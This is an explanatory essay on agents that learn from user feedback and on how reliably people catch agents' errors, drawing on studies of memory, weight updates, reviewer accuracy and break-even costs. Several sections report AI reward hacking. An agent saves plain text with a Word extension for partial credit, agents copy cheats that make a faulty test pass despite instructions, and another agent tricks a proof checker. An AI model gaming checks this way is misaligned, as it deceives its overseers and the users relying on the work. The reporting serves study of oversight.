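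DEAL has 1,800 research tasks, such as checking whether a paper's code matches its description, and 2,000 office tasks, such as producing a workbook from several spreadsheets. The tasks share files and methods, so experience with one can help with another. A further 200 tasks of each kind test what the agent has learned by the end. A model plays the user. It has a hidden list of criteria for each task and returns a score and a written comment.

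To measure the benefit of learning, Tan and colleagues compare the agent with a copy of itself that never learns. Over T tasks, the average gain from a learning method U is

$$J_T(U) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[u_t(\tau_t) - u_t(\tau_t^{\text{base}})\right].$$

τ_t is the learning agent's trajectory on task t, τ_t^base is the unchanged agent's, and u_t is the user's score. 𝔼 stands for the average over the randomness in what the agents do. If the learning agent scores 40, 60 and 70 on three tasks and the other scores 40, 50 and 50, the average gain is 10 points. The formula counts performance throughout the agent's working life, so an agent that learns slowly gets a low figure even if it is good at the end.

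The simplest method trains the agent on the attempt that the user saw, but a low score doesn't show the agent what a better attempt would look like. In Self-Rewarded Exploration, a method from Tan and colleagues, the software saves a copy of the files before the agent starts. After the user has judged the result, the agent makes seven more attempts whenever the computer is free, each in a fresh copy of the files and without seeing the judgement.

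The original model, which never changes, marks these attempts. It first reads the task, the user's score and comment, and the attempt they refer to, and turns them into a marking scheme. It then marks each new attempt three times and takes the median. If r_k is the mark for attempt k, r̄ is the average of the seven marks and s is their standard deviation, the attempt's advantage is

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar{r}}{s}.$$

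Training makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in attempts with a positive advantage, meaning a score above the average, and less likely to repeat what it did in the others. If the model marks all seven attempts 10 points too high, the average also rises by 10 and the advantages stay the same. Tan and colleagues leave the user's own score out of this average because the model tends to give higher marks. In 29 of 100 sampled tasks, including the user's score would have made a good first attempt look worse than average.

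### When practice outweighs marking errors

Making more attempts raises the chance that one of them is good, but the model has to recognise it. Let R be an attempt's true score. Suppose the model's mark is R + b + e, where b is a bias that is the same for every attempt at the task and e is an individual error no larger than ε in either direction. Tan and colleagues prove that picking the attempt with the highest mark out of K does better on average than making a single attempt if

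$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{k \le K} R_k\right] - \mathbb{E}[R_1] > 2\varepsilon.$$

The left side is the difference between the best of K attempts and a typical one. The right side is the largest loss that individual errors can cause, because the best attempt might be marked ε too low and a worse one ε too high.

In a sample of 100 research tasks, a typical attempt was worth 29.9 points out of 100 and the best of seven was worth 60.1. The difference is about 30 points, so the proof's condition holds if no single marking error exceeds 15. The attempts actually chosen were worth 50.2 points on average, about 10 fewer than the best, because of marking errors. When the model wrote its marking scheme without the user's judgement, the chosen attempts were worth 44.1. The proof is about choosing one attempt, whereas the training uses all seven. It therefore explains why the method can work but doesn't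 guarantee that the agent will improve.

### Results against memory-based methods

Tan and colleagues compared their method with three others. Two of these keep the weights frozen. CASCADE stores successful cases and retrieves them as examples, and EvoSkill turns feedback into written skills. The third, REINFORCE++, changes the weights but trains only on the attempt that the user judged. Every method used the same agent, Gemma4-E4B-IT, a small model from Google. The table gives the average gain during the work and the score on the 200 new tasks afterwards, both in points out of 100.

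| Method | Research: gain | Research: new tasks | Office: gain | Office: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0 | 21.3 | 0 | 40.2 |
| EvoSkill | −1.1 | 26.9 | −6.5 | 40.9 |
| CASCADE | +2.5 | 24.9 | +0.9 | 45.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | +5.6 | 37.0 | −0.4 | 44.5 |
| Self-Rewarded Exploration | +10.7 | 41.2 | +4.5 | 46.8 |

On research tasks, both methods that changed the model's weights did far better than the memory-based ones. On new office tasks, Self-Rewarded Exploration was only 1.2 points ahead of CASCADE, which is too small a gap to show which is better on 200 tasks. The training didn't noticeably damage the model's general abilities. Its average on seven standard tests was 52.91 before the office tasks and 52.87 after.

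Most of the improvement on research tasks came from practice rather than from the user's judgements. An agent that made the seven extra attempts but marked them without user feedback reached 37.4 on the new tasks, slightly more than the agent that trained only on users' scores. Adding the judgements raised this to 41.2. With fewer attempts, the agent scored below REINFORCE++, reaching 33.9 with three and 36.5 with five. The whole run on the 1,800 research tasks took 24 hours on a machine with eight high-end Nvidia processors, about a third longer than REINFORCE++.

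The memory-based methods were at a disadvantage because small models seldom used their memory. In a separate check, Qwen3.5-9B opened the skills available to it less than 1% of the time. GLM-5.2, a more capable model, opened its own skills 80% of the time, and its score on research tasks rose from 81.1 without skills to 87.5 with them. So the table shows that retraining suits small models that a company runs itself, but not that memory is a poor choice for a strong model.

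Practice also requires an environment that the software can copy. Copying a folder of spreadsheets is easy, but a company can't make seven copies of a supplier's website or of a conversation with a customer. Simulated users gave all the feedback in DEAL, and Tan and colleagues list trials with real users as a next step.

### Memory and weights on the same tasks

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) got the opposite ranking. They tested Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks across four settings: fixing a code library, working with files through apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory and repairing database queries. The average success rate was 28.8% with no learning. It rose to 37.0% with weight updates, to 49.4% when the model's input included records of successful past attempts, and to 51.6% with both.

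Several differences between the experiments help to explain this. Mirtaheri and colleagues put the records into the model's input, so the model didn't have to decide to look for them. Each setting had only 21 to 44 tasks, which is enough for memory but not much for training. In the 44-task setting, weight updates did about as well as memory. In DEAL, the agent had barely improved on new research tasks after 100 judgements but had gained about 11 points after 300. The agent in Mirtaheri and colleagues' test also attempted each task at least 16 times and received a grade each time, far more feedback than it would get in an office.

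Memory also made the agent less careful. With past attempts in its input, it wasted less time rediscovering how the apps worked, but it skipped checks that the new task needed. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a query without running it first. Agents that also received weight updates went back to checking, perhaps because training had rewarded attempts that included a check. A company whose agent learns only through memory may therefore see more careless work as the agent gets faster.

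A company that changes models can reuse the rules stored in memory, but it has to repeat any training that updated the old model's weights. In Tablan and colleagues' test, Mistral Large succeeded 28.9% of the time when it read rules written by Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 17.0% while building up its own. Sonnet's success rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral Large's rules.

### What a mistaken approval teaches

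People who review agents' work miss errors, so some approvals will be wrong. Tablan and colleagues didn't test wrong feedback, but their instructions to the agent suggest how it would respond. After an approval, the agent saves what it did under the title "VERIFIED RULE", and later reflections must not contradict or weaken a rule with that title. If a reviewer approved a dinner expense wrongly filed under travel, the agent would save that mistake as a rule it couldn't later correct through reflection. Mistakenly rejecting a correctly filed dinner would leave a warning against filing it that way.

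One bad entry in an agent's memory can do a lot of harm. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) tested an agent on retail customer-service tasks for which its memory returned a lesson that people had confirmed was wrong. The agent succeeded in 40% of 60 attempts with the wrong lesson in place. Success rose to 55% when researchers removed the lesson and to 65% when they corrected it. *StateWise* (2026) similarly reports that deleting a wrong record reduces the harm but leaves the agent without information it needs.

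Even a deserved approval can produce a bad lesson, because it covers the result and not the reasoning. *Hippo*, a 2026 paper on agents that learn without retraining, describes an agent that had to list the software projects with more than 100 stars that a user had contributed to. The correct answer was that there were none. The model that wrote the lessons could see this answer, and it stored the advice to reply "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. On three related tasks where such projects existed, the agent retrieved the advice and replied "N/A" in all eight attempts at each. According to *Hippo*, a later version hid the answer from the model writing the lessons and ignored lucky successes. It stored a procedure for sorting the projects by stars, and the agent then got all three tasks right every time.

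Deleting a wrong lesson from an agent's memory may not be enough if the agent has already acted on it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a wrong lesson shapes the agent's later attempts, and how the agent then draws new lessons from those attempts that contain the same error. A company would have to trace and remove those lessons as well.

When an agent learns something wrong through its weights, there is no entry to delete. Tan and colleagues ran into this problem while building DEAL. Some tasks required a Word document, and the agent sometimes saved plain text with a Word file extension instead. The simulated user judged only the text and gave partial credit, so training made the agent do this more often. The researchers fixed it with a program that gives zero to any file in the wrong format.

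Training that rewards bad behavior on one task can lead a model to misbehave on others. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes a 2025 finding by Anthropic that models misbehaved in unrelated situations after learning to cheat on coding tasks during training.

### Tests with misleading feedback

Tan and colleagues also tested their method with poor feedback. They trained agents on 320 research tasks and replaced some of the user's comments with confident but wrong advice. With wrong advice on 80% of the tasks, the agent scored 28.95 on new tasks, compared with 21.30 before training and 28.23 for an agent that practised with no user feedback. In the main experiment, with accurate feedback, the agent had reached 32.56 after 300 tasks. The wrong advice therefore removed most of the benefit of feedback, but the agent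 still did no worse than the one that practised without any.

The method has some protection against bad advice because the model also reads the task when it writes the marking scheme. In one case, a comment told the agent to write a report instead of the spreadsheet the task asked for, but the marking scheme still required the spreadsheet. In another, a comment told the agent to reverse the task's highest-to-lowest ranking, and one criterion in the marking scheme adopted the reversed order. There would be no such protection against bad advice about unwritten conventions, since the task description doesn't mention them.

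The researchers changed only the comments and left the scores accurate. They didn't test what happens when a reviewer approves faulty work and so also gives it a high score. Their formula suggests that a wrong approval does no harm if it raises the marks of all seven attempts equally. But if the marking scheme now rewards booking dinners under travel, attempts with the error gain marks and the others lose them. That difference changes the advantages, so the agent learns to repeat the error.

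### When other agents see the approved work

In an office with several agents, one approved mistake can become an example for all of them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Making the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheating.

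Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams where they could read each other's earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. The check accepted any code that passed the tests, including cheats. Among agents that could see an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but the effect appeared in every OpenAI model Vaid tested and in two small open-weight ones. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

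Agents seem to copy a cheat partly because it shows them a method that works and partly because an "accepted" label suggests the method is allowed. They copied the same cheat much more often when it was labelled "accepted" than when it was labelled "rejected" or had no label. But in one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Rejecting bad work therefore solves only part of the problem if other agents can still read it.

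The habit of cheating carried over to new problems when the agent stayed in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a second problem with no examples in view, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect had disappeared. This is mildly reassuring about memory, but an agent instructed to save every approved method as a rule would pass on more of the habit than these notes did.

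Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems. But something similar happened without planting when agents worked on mathematical proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent found a way to trick the proof checker. The system automatically saved accepted proofs in a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the false ones. Copying might be even harder to prevent in an office. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating, but an agent that finds an approved expense claim with a dinner filed under travel may have no instruction against copying it.

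Warnings from honest agents worked much better before an approval than after it. When an honest agent had posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was labelled "accepted". Withdrawing the approval helped somewhat. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. The code was still in the record for them to copy, and Vaid did not test removing it.

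## What people catch and miss when they check an agent's work

An agent that treats approval as proof of success will save the mistakes its reviewer misses as examples of correct work, so it matters how often people approve faulty work. Two research groups measured this in experiments published in 2026. Most of the errors in these experiments were silent defects, meaning errors in finished work that no failed test or visible sign reveals, such as a client dinner filed under the wrong budget.

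### What a supervisor of Magentic-UI sees and can do

Magentic-UI is an open-source prototype that Microsoft built to study how people supervise agents. Its agent browses the web, writes and runs code, and handles files. The paper *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes how users can step in.

The agent first writes a plan as a short list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps or ask for changes, and the agent does nothing more until the user accepts the plan. For example, someone who wants a charger for a Surface laptop might change "Amazon" to Microsoft's own shop. Correcting a misunderstanding at this point takes seconds, whereas the task may run for minutes or hours.

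While the agent works, one half of the window shows the trace, which is the agent's account of its steps for the user, and the other half shows the live browser. The user can pause the agent, click in the browser, for example to choose a different seat on a shuttle bus, and then hand control back. The agent can also ask the user for help, though it is instructed to try everything else first.

Developers label each type of action in advance as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent must get the user's approval before an action that is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, but not before one that never is, such as scrolling. The effect of a click depends on the button, so a separate model decides whether the user has to approve each proposed click.

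Users can check the final answer by going back through the trace, where icons link the actions to screenshots. They can run several tasks at once, and a marker shows which ones are waiting for them. Microsoft has since released a successor, MagenticLite. According to Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5*, users can still see the agent's actions, take over from it and give approvals.

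A little help at the right moment can make an agent much more accurate. Mozannar and colleagues tested the agent, running on GPT-4o, on 162 questions from GAIA, a test for general AI assistants. It answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% when another model simulated a user who had a human-written plan for each question. The agent asked the simulated user for help on only 10% of the questions, but the simulated user also supplied the final answer on the 18% where the agent gave none.

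Unlike the simulated user, a real supervisor usually has to notice that something is wrong. The approvals also don't help with every kind of error. For example, reading a price from a web page doesn't change anything on the page, so the agent has no reason to ask permission, even if it reads the wrong price.

### Ten wrong answers out of twelve

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, published in February 2026 by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft, reports three studies of how well people check this agent. Each study had 12 participants, recruited from employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

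In the first study, each participant supervised three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a cookery site, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. Excluding attempts that timed out or had technical faults, the agent got the wrong result in one of nine pizza attempts, five of ten recipe attempts and ten of twelve aquarium attempts. This count was lenient because the researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else.

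The agent's most common mistake in the aquarium task was estimating the youth price when it couldn't find it, which happened in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The estimate went into an ordinary calculation, and the final answer looked like any other sum of money. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

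In the one failed attempt at the pizza task, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it. Opening the cart in the browser would have shown only two.

Participants checked in very different ways. One went through the code and all the screenshots, while another glanced at the results as they appeared. Several looked at the trace only if the answer seemed odd, so they could miss wrong answers that were plausible. One noticed that the aquarium prices came from an unofficial site and decided to trust them anyway. Another saw that the agent had found five of six recipes and considered that good enough, which is reasonable if the user only wants something to cook. Many found the trace long and repetitive, and some struggled to follow it again after working on another task.

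These results measure how the person and the agent performed together. The researchers didn't run the same tasks without supervision, so the results show how many errors got through but not how many the participants prevented.

### Three shorter versions of the trace

If a full trace is too long to read, a summary might help people find errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three kinds of summary in their second study. The flowchart shows the agent's main actions in order. The citation design gives a short justification of the answer with links to screenshots. The specification has a checklist of what must be true for the answer to be right, and then a list of assumptions the agent made, such as that a family buying museum membership won't bring guests.

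The participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, looked at finished tasks and decided whether each answer was correct. They could also say they had too little information, and on some tasks the researchers counted this as the right response.

| Summary | Right judgement on wrong answers | Right judgement on correct answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
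| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy. For the aquarium task, it is sensible to go to the website, find the prices and multiply them by the number of visits, even if one of the prices is a guess. The list of assumptions shows the guess, and several participants praised the list. But some felt lost without the order of events, and people using the specification went back to the full trace more often than those using the other summaries.

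Each design had its own three tasks, so the specification may have done better partly because its tasks were easier. The best and worst designs also differed by only six judgements out of 23 on wrong answers. On average, participants liked the full trace least, but those who also ranked the designs for checking put it first.

### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant line of the trace and the relevant part of a screenshot.

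Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers from an agent running on GPT-5, using the new interface for four and the ordinary trace for the other four. Half of the answers in each group were wrong. Participants could look things up in the browser and had about five minutes per task.

The researchers report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. This makes it possible to compare effects on different scales, such as seconds and confidence ratings. For two separate groups of observations, the formula is

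$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1 + n_2) - 9}\right)\frac{M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}}}{s}.$$

M is the average under each condition, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of observations, and s is their pooled standard deviation, which measures how much the observations vary. The term in brackets corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate effects. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

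When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the ordinary trace and 230 with the new interface. They were 41 seconds faster with the new interface, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the difference was about 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.65 after correction.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
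| Time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time on all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The new interface hardly improved accuracy. The percentages correspond to 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the ordinary trace and 37 with the new interface. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in both conditions, so the improvement came from rejecting two fewer right answers.

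But it made them more confident in the answers they wrongly accepted. The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly believed it had met still got a tick. Many participants checked what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. It is much harder to check whether the agent overlooked a better source. Each of the 12 participants felt that the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task.

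The intervals are wide. The one for time includes zero, so the saving could be due to chance, and the one for confidence barely excludes zero. Both should probably be even wider, because they treat each judgement as a separate observation even though some came from the same person. Many participants also redid the tasks themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life.

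Across both conditions, people accepted 22 of 48 wrong answers and rejected only two of 48 right ones. When Microsoft's Universal Verifier, the strict model judge, erred, it mostly rejected good work. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but the human reviewers were clearly much too ready to accept answers.

### Silent defects in working code

An answer about aquarium prices is hard to check without looking everything up again. Code is easier to check because a reviewer can run it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied whether running code helps people find silent defects.

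Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote a function directly into the participant's file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. They had to pass a set of automatic checks before handing the code in, but the researchers told them that these checks covered only basic functionality. There were three conditions:

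- **No defect.** The code was correct and passed the checks.
- **Silent defect.** The code was wrong but passed the checks.
- **Visible failure.** The code was wrong and failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem.

Each participant saw every condition once in each of two rounds. In one task, the function had to add up members' charges and subtract their refunds. The version with a silent defect ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but testing a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would, because the total should be zero.

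Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39%. Success depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund defect, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable function that merged two classes when one began exactly when the other ended. Dissanayake and colleagues chose the defects, so the overall rate would have been different with another set.

They also traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks:

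| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a relevant test or question | 26 |
| Fixed it some other way | 2 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than the required checks, so few misses came from skipping the review. The largest group reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" the code without naming anything that might be wrong. To test code usefully, a person needs an idea of how it could fail and then has to read the result correctly. A company that records only whether someone opened a file or ran a test would count nearly all of these tasks as reviewed.

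### Confidence, time and skill

After each task, participants rated how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where the silent defect remained, they chose 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost the same whether they had fixed the defect or not (4.30 and 4.12 in the first round). Asking reviewers how confident they are is therefore a poor way to find work that needs another look.

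Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked worked somewhat better. They rated their thoroughness 4.14 out of 5 on average when they fixed a silent defect and 3.49 when they didn't. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's tasks, because people who generally rated themselves high had not checked more than people who rated themselves low.

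Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time was probably spent fixing the defect after finding it, so the difference doesn't mean that another five minutes would have exposed every defect. In the successful attempts, participants also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would find a defect.

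More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these rates are uncertain. The share fixed did not rise with experience of using AI agents. Someone who delegates work to an agent every day may be good at getting results from it but no better than others at judging those results.

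Even the advanced programmers left six of their 14 silent defects in place. Less experienced programmers missed more defects but were not correspondingly less confident. This is a problem because one of the main attractions of agents is that they let people produce work beyond their own ability. Someone who can't write a tax calculation can still get one from an agent, but will have trouble thinking of a case that would expose a mistake in it.

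Feedback may help people check better. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had performed in a fuller test. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence barely changed. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were more often relevant to the task, and they were much better at recognising a defect when they had evidence of it. Every participant got this feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

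### How long a warning lasts

People do pay attention when an agent makes an obvious mistake. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One recalled that a citation to an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things. Another watched an AI system's work closely at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

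The experiment gives tentative support to both accounts. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. A single success may have been enough to make them relax. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.046), but the 11 tasks came from only six people. Across all tasks, participants fixed 39% of silent defects before they had seen a visible failure in that round and 40% after. If a visible failure does act as a warning, the effect seems to wear off quickly.

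### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described these problems in 1983, long before AI agents, in "Ironies of Automation", an article about the control rooms of factories and power plants. Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, but they leave the operator to watch over the automation and take control when it fails. People are bad at watching a display on which almost nothing happens. They also lose the skill to take over, because they no longer do the job themselves. Both problems get worse as the automation improves, since failures become rarer and operators get less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators.

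The argument applies fairly directly to office work. A clerk who has filed hundreds of expense claims knows that the finance team rejects claims covering two trips. A new clerk who has only approved an agent's claims may never learn this. The difference between beginners and advanced programmers suggests that such knowledge helps people check an agent's work. There is less evidence that delegation erodes it. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described getting "rusty" at coding, but their experiment didn't follow anyone long enough to measure a loss of skill.

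Later researchers studied complacency, the tendency of people to become less watchful when automation is reliable. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people do several simulated flight tasks at once while an automatic system monitored the engines. People missed more of the system's failures when its reliability had been constant than when it had varied. They detected its failures well when watching the system was their only task. This suggests that people may miss more errors when they supervise several agents at once, which is how many participants in Microsoft's first study wanted to work.

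Adding a second person doesn't necessarily catch more errors. In a 2000 flight simulation study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, two-person crews were just as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automatic system had failed to report, and to follow its advice when other instruments contradicted it.

The cockpit comparison is limited because a pilot usually knows what a normal reading looks like, while someone reviewing an agent's report often has to work out what a correct one would contain.

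It is also hard to know whether reviewers at work catch more or fewer errors than these participants did. Half of the answers in Microsoft's third study were wrong, and the coding agent's first version was wrong in two tasks out of three. Companies would soon stop using an agent that failed so often, and research on complacency suggests that people are less alert when errors are rare. But people responsible for real accounts have stronger reasons to be careful, and they know their own company's rules. One participant in the coding experiment admitted making less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. The coding participants were aged 19 to 35 and wore smart glasses to record their eye movements, which most people don't do when they review code.

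### When people make good work worse

A person who checks an agent's work can also spoil something that was right. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), a randomised trial from Yale University, participants did the work themselves with a chatbot's help and did not review finished work. The trial is known for showing that human review cancels out the benefits of stronger AI models, but it didn't quite test that.

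Merali randomly assigned each of more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 AI models, ranging from Llama-2 to GPT-5, or to a control group with no AI. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included evaluating contracts and revising a report. Experts graded the results out of 7. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for a grade of 5 or higher.

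The quality comparison covers only analysis and writing tasks that needed no outside tools. People without AI averaged 3.52, and people with AI averaged 4.34. Merali also had the experts grade answers that the models produced alone, in a single attempt. These scores rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models averaged more than 6. For people working with a model, the corresponding change was practically nothing (−0.03 points). People improved on the answers of weak models, but with the strongest models they handed in worse work than the models produced alone.

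Better models may still have brought people a modest gain in the trial, but a gain as large as the models' own improvement is unlikely. The estimate of −0.03 has a standard error of 0.155, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.33 to 0.27. Readers of Merali's online summary, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, criticised the lack of error bars and suggested that the flat trend might depend on two unusual models.

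Merali suggests that users aim for a fixed level of quality and stop there, but acknowledges that the experiment wasn't designed to explain the result. But the average grade with AI was below the 5 that would have doubled participants' pay, so many had a good reason to hand in something better. Perhaps they couldn't tell that the model's answer was better than their own, or never got its best answer because they asked for the work in pieces.

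The flat trend doesn't appear in every study either. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), an earlier trial with 300 professional translators, found that a tenfold increase in computing power raised the grades of AI-assisted work by 0.18 standard deviations. People may benefit more from a stronger model when they can easily compare its output with the original.

*CoworkerBench* (2026), a more recent test with much stronger models, found a similar gap between people and models working alone. It simulates workdays in an organisation, and it also put people in the agent's place and gave them an AI assistant. These people met 58.7% of the requirements, while on the same tasks GPT-6.2 Astra met 93.7% working alone and Claude Fable 5.2 met 89.3%. Here too, people were doing the work rather than reviewing it, so the gap may reflect requirements they overlooked as well as good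 suggestions they ignored or changed.

The form of the review may affect how often people damage good work. In Microsoft's third study, participants could only accept or reject an answer, and they rarely rejected a good one. A reviewer who rewrites the agent's work has many more chances to damage it. To test this directly, researchers could give people finished work, some good and some faulty, and have experts grade it before and after the review.

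## When checking costs more than it saves

Time spent reviewing an agent's work reduces the time the agent saves. If checking an expense claim takes as long as filling one in, the employer gains nothing from using the agent, even if every claim is right.

### A break-even rule

Suppose a task takes a person H minutes by hand. Delegating it takes I minutes of writing instructions and C minutes of checking. The agent's work is right with probability p, and when it is wrong the person spends R minutes redoing it. On average, a delegated task takes

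$$T = I + C + (1-p)R$$

minutes of human time, and delegation saves time when T is less than H. The formula leaves out the agent's running time, because the person can do something else meanwhile.

As an illustration, suppose a task takes an hour to do or redo (H = R = 60), the instructions take 5 minutes, the check takes 15, and the agent is right 70% of the time. Using the agent then takes an average of 5 + 15 + 0.3 × 60 = 38 minutes, which saves 22. There is no saving if the check takes 37 minutes or more. With a 15-minute check, the agent only has to be right more than a third of the time, because when R equals H the rule reduces to p > (I + C)/H. An agent that usually fails can therefore be worth using if its failures are quick to spot. With a 55-minute check, even an agent that never fails saves nothing, because the instructions and the check together take the full hour.

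Teaching an agent also takes time, but only once. If it takes two hours to record a demonstration, edit the skill and watch some trial runs, and the agent then saves 22 minutes per task, the employer recovers those two hours on the sixth task. That is half a year for a monthly report and six years for an annual one, by which time the software has probably changed. This assumes the agent is useless without teaching. If it was already right 70% of the time and teaching raises this to 90%, the extra saving is 12 minutes per task, and the employer recovers the two hours on the tenth.

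### When reviewers miss errors

So far the reviewer catches everything. If the reviewer catches only a share d of the errors, and each missed one costs L minutes to put right later, the average becomes

$$T = I + C + (1-p)\big[dR + (1-d)L\big].$$

People fixed 39% of the silent defects in the coding experiment. At that rate, if each missed error adds 240 minutes, the illustrative task takes about 71 minutes on average, 11 more than doing it by hand. Without the check, it would take 77. Checking therefore saves time once the task has been delegated, but delegating it is worthwhile only if reviewers catch at least 59% of the errors.

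This comparison doesn't count mistakes people make when they do the task themselves. If they leave an equally expensive mistake in more than about one task in 22, delegation is again the better choice.

A timesheet would show none of this. Nobody redoes work that nobody has found fault with, so the time up to delivery falls from 38 minutes to 27 when the reviewer misses most of the errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, therefore argues that any claim about time saved should come with the number of extra errors that got through. Dividing one by the other gives a break-even cost:

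$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{minutes saved per task}}{\text{extra missed errors per task}}.$$

In the example, dividing the 33 minutes saved by the 0.183 missed errors gives 180 minutes per error. Delegation is worthwhile only if a missed error does less than three hours' worth of damage. An employer can compare that threshold with what a wrong invoice or tax return would cost.

Lijo applied the formula to an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task the researchers picked because the model handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. The model was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to catch and undo, and few clients would estimate so little time. GPT-4 is long out of date, but people can misplace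 their trust in a newer model in the same way.

### Why too little checking looks efficient

How long should a reviewer look? Lijo's answer comes from the theory of search, which the US Navy developed in the 1940s. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability q, and a reviewer who keeps looking for it needs κ minutes on average to find it. After V minutes the chance of having found it is $1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$. Each extra minute adds less than the one before, so the reviewer should stop when another minute of looking is worth less than a minute. That happens at

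$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{L-R}.$$

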